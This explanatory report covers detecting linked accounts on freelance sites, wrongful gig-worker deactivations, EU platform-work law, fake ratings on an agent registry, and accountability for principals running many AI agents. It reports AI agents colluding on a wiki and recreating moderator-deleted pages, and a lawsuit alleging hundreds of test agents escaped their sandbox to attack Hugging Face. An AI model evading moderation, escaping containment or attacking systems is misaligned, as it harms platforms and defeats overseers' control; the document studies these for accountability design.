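Two friends who informally pass work to each other have no record on the site to explain their ties, unlike a declared agency. They may be breaking the site's rules, but it would still be wrong to identify them as one operator, because they are two people.

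Honest workers can look linked because VPN users share IP addresses with strangers and people who use the same AI tools share phrasing. If 168,000 of a million workers used one proposal tool, they would form about 14 billion pairs with similar wording. A site could reduce this problem by giving almost no weight to text from its own tool, since it knows which workers used it.

An overall false-positive rate doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall across groups of workers. Suppose 2% of honest workers live with another worker, and a detector wrongly flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1%, the same as in the first example. Sites should therefore test detectors separately on workers who share a home and on those who share an office.

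### A false finding on a German-language wiki

Researchers' own analytical mistakes can also create the appearance of coordination. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examines the records of a small German-language wiki that thousands of AI agents used as a message board for about six weeks in mid-2026. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models, passed each other answers to research tasks while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages.

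Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would explain. Murtuza counted the pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names many times to see what count would arise by chance. The first run gave a p-value of about 0.0005, meaning that chance alone would produce a count that high roughly once in 2,000 tries.

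That result was worthless because the program had discarded all pairs by the same agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted as coordination. Shuffling the names would nearly always give some pairs the same name twice, lowering the count whether or not the agents had coordinated. Murtuza noticed the problem because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total number of pairs.

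Besides this circular choice of pairs, Murtuza identified three other pitfalls:

- *One label per edit.* The program gave each edit the first label that fitted. A broad label absorbed most edits, and four rarer kinds of behaviour all came out as zero.
- *Records that failed to match.* The program removed rarely active agents too early, two files wrote page names differently, and the software silently dropped some timestamps. At first, the program matched none of 5,217 deletions to a page's history. After the repairs it matched 3,969.
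- *Pages that everyone visits.* Many unrelated agents edited the front page and a few similar pages. Including just eight of these raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

The last pitfall is probably the most likely to recur on a labor site, where a popular job or a busy VPN server could make hundreds of strangers look connected. Murtuza left these pages out of the timing test but kept them in the rest of the analysis, because the agents' fight with the moderator over the front page was real evidence.

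After the corrections, 88.6% of the pairs were edits by two different agents, significantly less than chance would produce. The main pattern was agents making several edits in a row to the same page. But the agents did coordinate. About 32% of all edits contained language typical of their relay messages, and 53 agents recreated pages that the moderator had deleted. The timing test could not show this coordination, and Murtuza warns that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

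Pages also had less activity in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza takes this as a sign that deletion discouraged the agents, but the moderator presumably deleted pages that agents had just edited, so activity might have fallen anyway.

### Wrongful removals and appeals

The best public figures on wrongful removal come from ride-hailing and other gig work, and they include removals for many reasons besides suspected duplicate accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

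By contrast, *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites City of Chicago data showing that fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 removed drivers got their accounts back. Both figures could be right, since a survey of platform workers may miss people who lost their accounts for good.

Neither figure shows how many removals were mistakes. A low reinstatement rate could mean that companies remove the right people or that they rarely admit errors, and drivers told Walk-Morris that the appeals favour the companies. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that several Uber drivers got their accounts back after the station took up their cases. Those cases suggest that the ordinary appeals process misses some errors, but they are too few to estimate how many.

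Reviewing flagged accounts helps only if the reviewer has new evidence. Suppose staff review the 14,450 flagged accounts from the first example, uphold 95% of the correct flags and clear 90% of the honest workers. The share of bans that are correct rises from 31% to 81%. If staff see only the score that triggered the flag, they will probably agree with it most of the time, and that share will hardly change.

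The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud without any personal contact. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that one driver's claim failed on this point because Uber had held a personal interview first.

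In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for letting software block drivers on suspicion of fraud between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, even the temporary blocks counted as automated decisions because no human took part. Uber has appealed and, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, has stopped the practices. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, but even a brief suspension costs a driver income.

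### What European law allows

The fine was based on the European Union's general data protection law. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), adds rules for sites that organise paid work and manage it with automated systems. It covers both online work and deliveries if the worker is in the EU, wherever the site is based.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system contributed to the decision, the site must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the site has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the site must correct it or, where it can't, offer compensation.

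The rights to reasons and review don't apply to "business users", which an earlier EU regulation defines as people who sell to consumers through an online service. A freelancer who designs wedding invitations for couples may therefore have to rely on that regulation's complaint rules, while one who builds web shops for companies could use the directive. The rule that a human must decide applies to business users too.

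The directive also prohibits sites from comparing a worker's biometric data with a database to establish the worker's identity. A site may still check a face against data that the same person supplied earlier, if other data protection rules allow it. That check would not stop the operator who put one face in five forged documents. Searching for the same face across accounts might, but it is probably illegal. A site could argue that looking for duplicates doesn't establish anyone's identity, but the directive's preamble describes the banned practice as "one-to-many identification", which is very close to a duplicate search.

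The ban spares honest workers the false matches of a site-wide face search. A site can't avoid the ban by hiring an outside company to run the search, because the preamble applies the same obligations to contractors. It is less clear whether a site could accept a personhood credential from an independent issuer that had searched its own database.

The European Union wants sites to verify identities reliably, partly because some people rent their delivery accounts to undocumented migrants or minors. Sites can use documents, payment records and one-to-one face checks. But their automated systems are not allowed to process private conversations, collect data while a person isn't offering or doing work, or infer migration status. These limits would rule out some of the data that could link accounts.

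Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Most workers in the EU therefore still depend mainly on data protection law and their own country's existing protections.

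Some U.S. cities have passed laws on deactivating app workers. Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* reports that a federal appeals panel upheld Seattle's law against a free-speech challenge, and that Uber and Instacart want the court to reconsider. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* covers another city's law, which would bar Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. A district court blocked that law, and unions support an appeal.

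### Whether explanations teach operators to evade

Platforms object that an explanation helps guilty workers as well as innocent ones. In the Dutch litigation, Uber argued that sharing information about its anti-fraud processes could help people get around them, as BDK Advokati reports. The worry is reasonable, because an operator with twenty personas can lose one, read the explanation and correct the other nineteen. The court nevertheless rejected the argument that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine security, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*.

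When a site explains why it linked two personas, it has a much better case for withholding details about wording than about payments, because wording is easier to change. An operator who learns that two proposals used the same unusual sentence can have an AI model reword the rest within minutes. Learning that two personas' pay reached the same bank account is less useful, since the operator still has to find and maintain another account for each persona.

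An honest worker can do little with a notice that mentions only "suspicious activity". A worker who is told that the problem is a shared bank account can explain that it belongs to a spouse and send proof. The site can disclose the shared account without revealing how much weight it gave that evidence or what score triggers a suspension. It may have to leave out the other account holder's name to protect that person's privacy.

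The European Union's directive goes further and requires sites to tell workers the main factors their automated systems use and how important each one is. This information would be more useful to an operator than the reasons for a single suspension, because it describes the whole detector. If a dispute reaches court, the directive lets judges order a site to hand over confidential evidence under protective measures, so the details don't have to become public.

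Some honest workers could clear themselves without learning anything about the detector. If a site suspects that two flatmates are one person, it can ask both to join a video call at the same time. An operator who pays facilitators could also pass this test, but would need to get two of them on camera at once, which is harder at short notice.

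## Who answers when one principal runs many AI agents

Two flatmates can show they are two people by joining a video call together. AI agents can't do this, and they usually don't need to, because a company may openly run hundreds of them. The average owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents. A translation firm could run 200, one for each pair of languages, without deceiving anyone.

If an agent from such a firm loses or leaks a client's money or files, the client needs to find a principal who will answer for it. The client also needs to know which agents are independent when several of them bid for a job, rate each other or vouch for each other. The translation firm becomes a problem if three of its agents submit competing bids for one job, or if fifty of them give the other 150 perfect ratings.

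### Ratings on a public agent registry

An *agent registry* is a public list in which AI agents receive identifiers and, often, ratings. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can use it to register or rate an agent without permission. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, report that principals had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

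Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service, so most were probably placeholders.

The registry's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner can't rate it. But the rule applies to *wallets*, the blockchain accounts that own agents and submit ratings, and one person can have any number of wallets. To find reviewers who might share an operator, Xiong and colleagues looked at where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. A new wallet normally can't submit a rating until someone sends it a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee. They grouped reviewers whose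 wallets got their first money from the same wallet, and also followed the money through several steps and across the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged for a shared funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings that they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
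| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A single rating is usually enough to make an agent look trustworthy. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold for trust at an average score of 90 out of 100. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 new ratings of 100, rounded up, to reach that threshold. For an agent with four ratings that average 88, the formula gives 0.8, so one new rating lifts the average above the threshold, to 90.4. The median agent on each blockchain needed just one, partly because most agents had very few ratings.

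Faking a rating costs far less than these agents typically earn. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating there.

Almost no reviewer gave evidence of having used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry doesn't check these proofs, so they are not much help. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment and the same share of those with no claim.

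### Whether a shared funder means a shared operator

A shared funder is weak evidence on its own, because many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. If a fifth of Ethereum's 618 reviewers had used one such exchange, the rule would put about 124 strangers in a single group. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but their description of the rule doesn't mention excluding exchanges, so their percentages may include a fair number of honest reviewers. An older study of fraudulent websites, *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (2020), removed exchanges and similar services because two unrelated scammers may use the same one.

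Platforms that help people set up agents could cause the same error. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets. If a platform also sent each new owner a few cents for fees, all its customers would appear to share an operator.

Excluding exchanges also has a drawback. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) points out that coordinated wallets can look unconnected when their money comes through an exchange or another intermediary. A registry that ignores exchanges spares their honest customers, but it also misses any operator who funds wallets through them.

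Xiong and colleagues treat their groups as candidates and look for confirmation in their behaviour. The evidence is strongest on BNB Smart Chain, where one wallet funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Nearly three quarters of these ratings gave the same score, 70. The group wrote about 74% of all ratings on that blockchain, so most of the result there depends on one group that almost certainly had one operator.

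On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave like this. But a smart contract had funded the wallets, so the rule behind the 90.6% figure would apparently have missed them. The researchers found them by tracing who had triggered the contract.

The evidence is thinner on Ethereum. The paper describes nine wallets that shared one funder and gave three agents a total of 90 ratings, mostly perfect scores. Those nine are 2% of the roughly 454 reviewers flagged there, so the 73.5% figure relies much more on funding alone.

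Even a proven shared operator may not be trying to cheat. Some ratings record whether an agent is online or how fast it responds, and a testing company might well submit thousands of these automatically. The flagged ratings also didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Still, a tester who uses twenty wallets should count as one reviewer, even if they mean well.

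A safer method requires both a shared funder and similar behaviour. *ZAPs* (Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when sharing out rewards among users of blockchain financial services. The system also reduces a suspicious wallet's reward by degrees instead of cutting the wallet off, so a mistake does less harm. In simulations, it cut attackers' rewards by 30% to 90% and changed those of honest users by 1% to 8%. Three of the researchers work for the company that built the system.

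### The case for binding every agent to a principal

If every agent were linked to a verified principal, a client would not have to guess from payments who controls it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, uses the term *identity binding* for confirming the legal identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or the agent's actions. For example, each phone call an agent makes over the internet could carry the identity of the person who controls the agent.

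Chan and colleagues distinguish this from an *agent ID*, which holds information about one running copy of an agent. An ERC-8004 registration is roughly an ID without the binding, so a client can recognise the same agent later but can't tell who is behind it.

The strongest argument for binding agents to their principals is that the law can't do much without it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a court can't ask whether anyone was careless until it knows whose agent acted. They expect many principals to avoid being found, some by hiding behind large numbers of agents, much as companies hide behind layers of subsidiaries. Starting another agent is far easier than forming another company. Even honest principals have a mild reason to keep their agents untraceable, since any agent might one day cause harm they would have to pay for. If this is right, a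 voluntary scheme would miss many of the agents that matter most.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar principle, called traceable identity. Every action by an agent should be traceable to the agent that took it, whoever that agent was working for and the permissions it had. An agent's credentials should list what it may do and expire after a set time, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Agents that keep running after the person who started them has logged off are harder to handle, because their organisation has to decide whether the original permission still applies.

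Who could enforce such rules depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can record an owner for each of its own agents, and a marketplace can make verification a condition of entry. In an open environment, binding agents to their principals would need public infrastructure or legislation. Binding is therefore hardest in open markets like ERC-8004, where clients need it most. It is easiest inside a single company because everyone there already knows the principal.

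Knowing the principal may also not be enough, because an owner could build a good reputation with one program and then swap in a worse one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, therefore propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and a public record for holding the user accountable. They would also keep a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent's good record in translation doesn't count as evidence of skill in accounting. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a similar model that also includes traces of the agent's behaviour.

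These schemes are mostly untested. The evidence for the design by Zhang, Ma and colleagues consists of simulations and a prototype that measures the overhead of checking identities. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether any such framework would work at scale.

Binding would also let a registry limit each principal's influence. Xiong and colleagues recommend applying such limits to principals instead of wallets, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. If the registry had allowed each principal one rating per agent, the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain would have had 312 ratings instead of 21,863. A freelance site could similarly tell a client that three bids come from one translation firm.

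A cap makes it much more expensive to fake independent ratings. Twenty extra ratings on Base cost about five cents at the median fee. They would cost $4,000 if each had to come from a different verified principal and recruiting each facilitator cost $200, as assumed in the earlier comparison of rented personas.

When nobody has verified the principals, Xiong and colleagues would accept groups based on shared funding. The 124 customers of one exchange might then have to share the influence of a single reviewer, so each customer's opinion would hardly count, although this is a milder injustice than losing an account.

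### The case for open entry

Many agents sell things too cheap to justify an identity check. The median payment in the Anduin study was one cent. If verifying a principal costs $2, an agent that earns a cent per request must answer 200 requests to recover that. The buyer risks one cent and can leave after a bad answer. Knowing the seller's legal name helps the buyer very little, because the loss is too small to sue over.

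Zhang and colleagues, the AgentValve team, argue that letting agents register and trade freely makes markets more efficient. Their system limits how much money buyers can have at risk, and does so without identifying anyone. A seller can also build trust under a pseudonym. An agent with two years of satisfied clients has a lot to lose by cheating, even if none of them knows who owns it.

Compulsory identification would also shut out people without the right documents, as it can on freelance sites, and an issuer could refuse others for political or commercial reasons. Some principals have good reasons to stay anonymous. If a newspaper's agent had to identify its owner when requesting documents from a company, the company would learn that the newspaper was investigating it.

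These arguments are convincing for small, self-contained purchases but much weaker when an agent needs access to a client's files or systems, because it can then do damage that costs far more than its fee. The amount of identification should probably depend on what the agent could damage. ERC-8004's designers had a similar idea and planned a separate registry for independent checks of important work, but nobody had launched it on the three blockchains by the end of Xiong and colleagues' study.

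Advocates of open entry and advocates of binding could also compromise by separating two pieces of information. A client who wants independent bids needs to know whether two agents have the same principal, but doesn't necessarily need to know who that principal is.

### One job, four agents

Suppose a retailer pays agent A $200 for a report on the prices of 1,000 competing products. Agent A pays agent B $40 to collect the prices, agent C $30 to check them and agent D $30 to write the report. The same principal runs B and C, and neither the retailer nor A's principal knows this.

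If B gets 100 prices wrong and an independent checker catches 90 of them, 10 remain. But C's principal also owns B and would rather not report B's mistakes. If C approves everything, all 100 errors remain and the retailer has spent $30 for nothing.

The retailer couldn't rely on public payment records to find the connection. Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base that included a code identifying a payment. For 668 of them, the payment went to a single escrow account shared by many agents. The escrow account later pays the sellers at other addresses, none of which matched a wallet that an agent had declared in the registry in the researchers' data.

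A better solution is a signed record of each hiring, which the agents pass up the chain to the retailer. Each record would include the task, the limits on what the agent may do, an expiry date and a code that stands for the principal:

| Agent | Hired by | Task | Principal's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The retailer | Produce the report | 7K2 |
| B | A | Collect prices | 4QX |
| C | A | Check prices | 4QX |
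| D | A | Write the text | 9MB |

The retailer would see the same code next to B and C and could ask for a different checker. To produce the codes, the agents could borrow the method that personhood credentials use for pseudonyms:

code = hash(principal's secret, job number)

An issuer would verify each principal and approve only one secret for it. B and C would then always produce the same code within one job but a different one in the next, so nobody could use the codes to track their principal across clients. The record would also need the principal's real name, encrypted so that only a court or an arbitrator could read it. Otherwise the retailer would know that B and C were connected but would not know whom to sue.

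**What rivals could learn.** If the record included real names and prices, the retailer would see that A pays its subcontractors $100 out of $200, and might hire them directly next time. A's competitors could copy its list of suppliers, and B's competitors could count B's sales. If the agents published the record on a blockchain, the information would stay there permanently. The agents could avoid most of this by leaving out prices, replacing names with codes that change with every job, and showing the record only to the retailer. The retailer would still learn that B and C are related, which their principal might want to keep quiet for an innocent reason, such as an unannounced merger.

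The simplest way for a principal to defeat the record is to leave something out. If D secretly passes the writing to another agent, no record of that hiring exists. The retailer could refuse to pay for undeclared subcontracting, but it would first have to notice it. Rented freelance accounts pose the same problem.

The principal could also set up two companies and put B in one and C in the other. If the issuer gives each company its own secret, the codes will differ. The issuer could prevent this by giving one secret to each human owner, however many companies that person has. Arbel and colleagues compare the task to the checks banks make on their customers and point to American rules that require certain businesses to report their real owners.

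Checking owners doesn't help if the second owner is a facilitator who signs the papers for a fee. Paying a facilitator may even be better value than renting a freelance account, because one facilitator can be the owner of a thousand agents on paper. But the operator still needs a separate facilitator for every party that is supposed to be independent. Faking one independent checker takes one facilitator, and filling a shortlist of five takes five, or four if the operator also bids openly. Each of them could expose the arrangement, and their payments may connect them to the same operator, so account linkage remains useful.

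Finally, if B and C run on the same AI model, C may overlook the errors B tends to make, even if their principals are separate. A retailer who wants an independent check should therefore ask who owns each agent and which model it uses.

### Who should pay for the harm

Suppose the retailer relies on the faulty report and loses $20,000. It could try to recover the money from a principal, the platform where it found agent A, a deposit, or the developer of the model.

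Under American agency law, as Arbel and colleagues summarise it, a principal is liable for harm that it authorised or later approved, and can be liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. Courts developed these rules for human agents and would have to adapt them to software, which has no legal standing of its own. The retailer would probably claim against A's principal, whose agent accepted the job and chose the checker. A's principal could then try to recover the money from the owner of B and C. This gives A's principal a good reason to compare the codes before hiring anyone.

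Holding the principal liable works only if the principal has money and a court can reach it. Principals may be abroad, insolvent or dead. A shell company with a thousand agents and $100 in the bank may be easy to identify, but suing it would recover almost nothing.

Arbel and colleagues also doubt that liability for principals is enough, because nobody can foresee or supervise everything a capable agent does. They propose a new kind of company, the *A-corp*, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property and be sued, and its decisions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate, which would make them traceable to the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect that the agents in charge would avoid causing damage because the company's own money would be at risk.

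The proposal seems better suited to contracts than to break-ins, since an agent doesn't need to show a certificate to steal data. The owners could also keep almost no money in the company unless the law set a minimum.

**The platform** often knows more than the client. It may hold the payments and registration details, and it can warn clients about shared ownership. If a platform advertised B and C as independent while its records showed one owner, it would be fair to make it bear part of the loss. Making platforms pay for everything agents do would probably lead them to admit only large, well-insured firms. That rule also wouldn't work for ERC-8004, because the registry runs on public blockchains and has no central operator to sue.

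**A deposit** lets a client recover money without finding the person behind the agents. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating, and sellers could do the same for their work. To deter cheating, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of losing the deposit. If C gains $50 by cheating and clients win half of their disputes, the deposit must be above $100. The registry would also have to set aside a separate amount for each open job, as AgentValve does with trust.

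Deposits still require someone to judge disputes, and a firm that sells $30 checks won't deposit $20,000. Deposits therefore work best for small, frequent jobs, where a lawsuit would cost more than the loss.

**The model developer** usually has money and is easy to find. It may also be the only party that can fix a flaw shared by thousands of agents. But in the retailer's case the main problem was that B and C had the same owner, which the developer had no way of knowing. Some developers also release models that anyone can download and run, and these developers can't supervise how the models are used afterwards.

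American states have begun to test how far developers' liability extends. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, in a case about a chatbot rather than groups of agents. The grounds include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

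California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing. In July, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, coordinating apparently without instructions to do so. OpenAI developed the models and was the agents' principal, and nobody disputes that the agents were its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is relying on its unfair competition law and public nuisance law. The state is asking for court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities.

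Although OpenAI is known to be the principal, the state still has to prove what the company knew and should have done. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from their testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has since said it is isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring.

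Even the number of incidents is unclear. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of withholding details about the full set of incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the state's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A law that required principals to be identified, but did not require them to report incidents, would leave the same reporting gap.

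How to count agents could matter again when a court sets the penalty. If the court treated the whole attack as one violation by each entity, the maximum would be $5,000. If it treated each of the 700 agents' actions as a separate violation by each entity, the maximum would be $3.5 million. Either amount is small for OpenAI, so the court orders and any restitution probably matter more.

The retailer would have a similar problem on a smaller scale. It could use the hiring records to prove that B and C had one principal. But to recover the $20,000 from A's principal for carelessness, it would still have to show that A's principal should have noticed the matching codes and that an independent checker would have prevented the loss.
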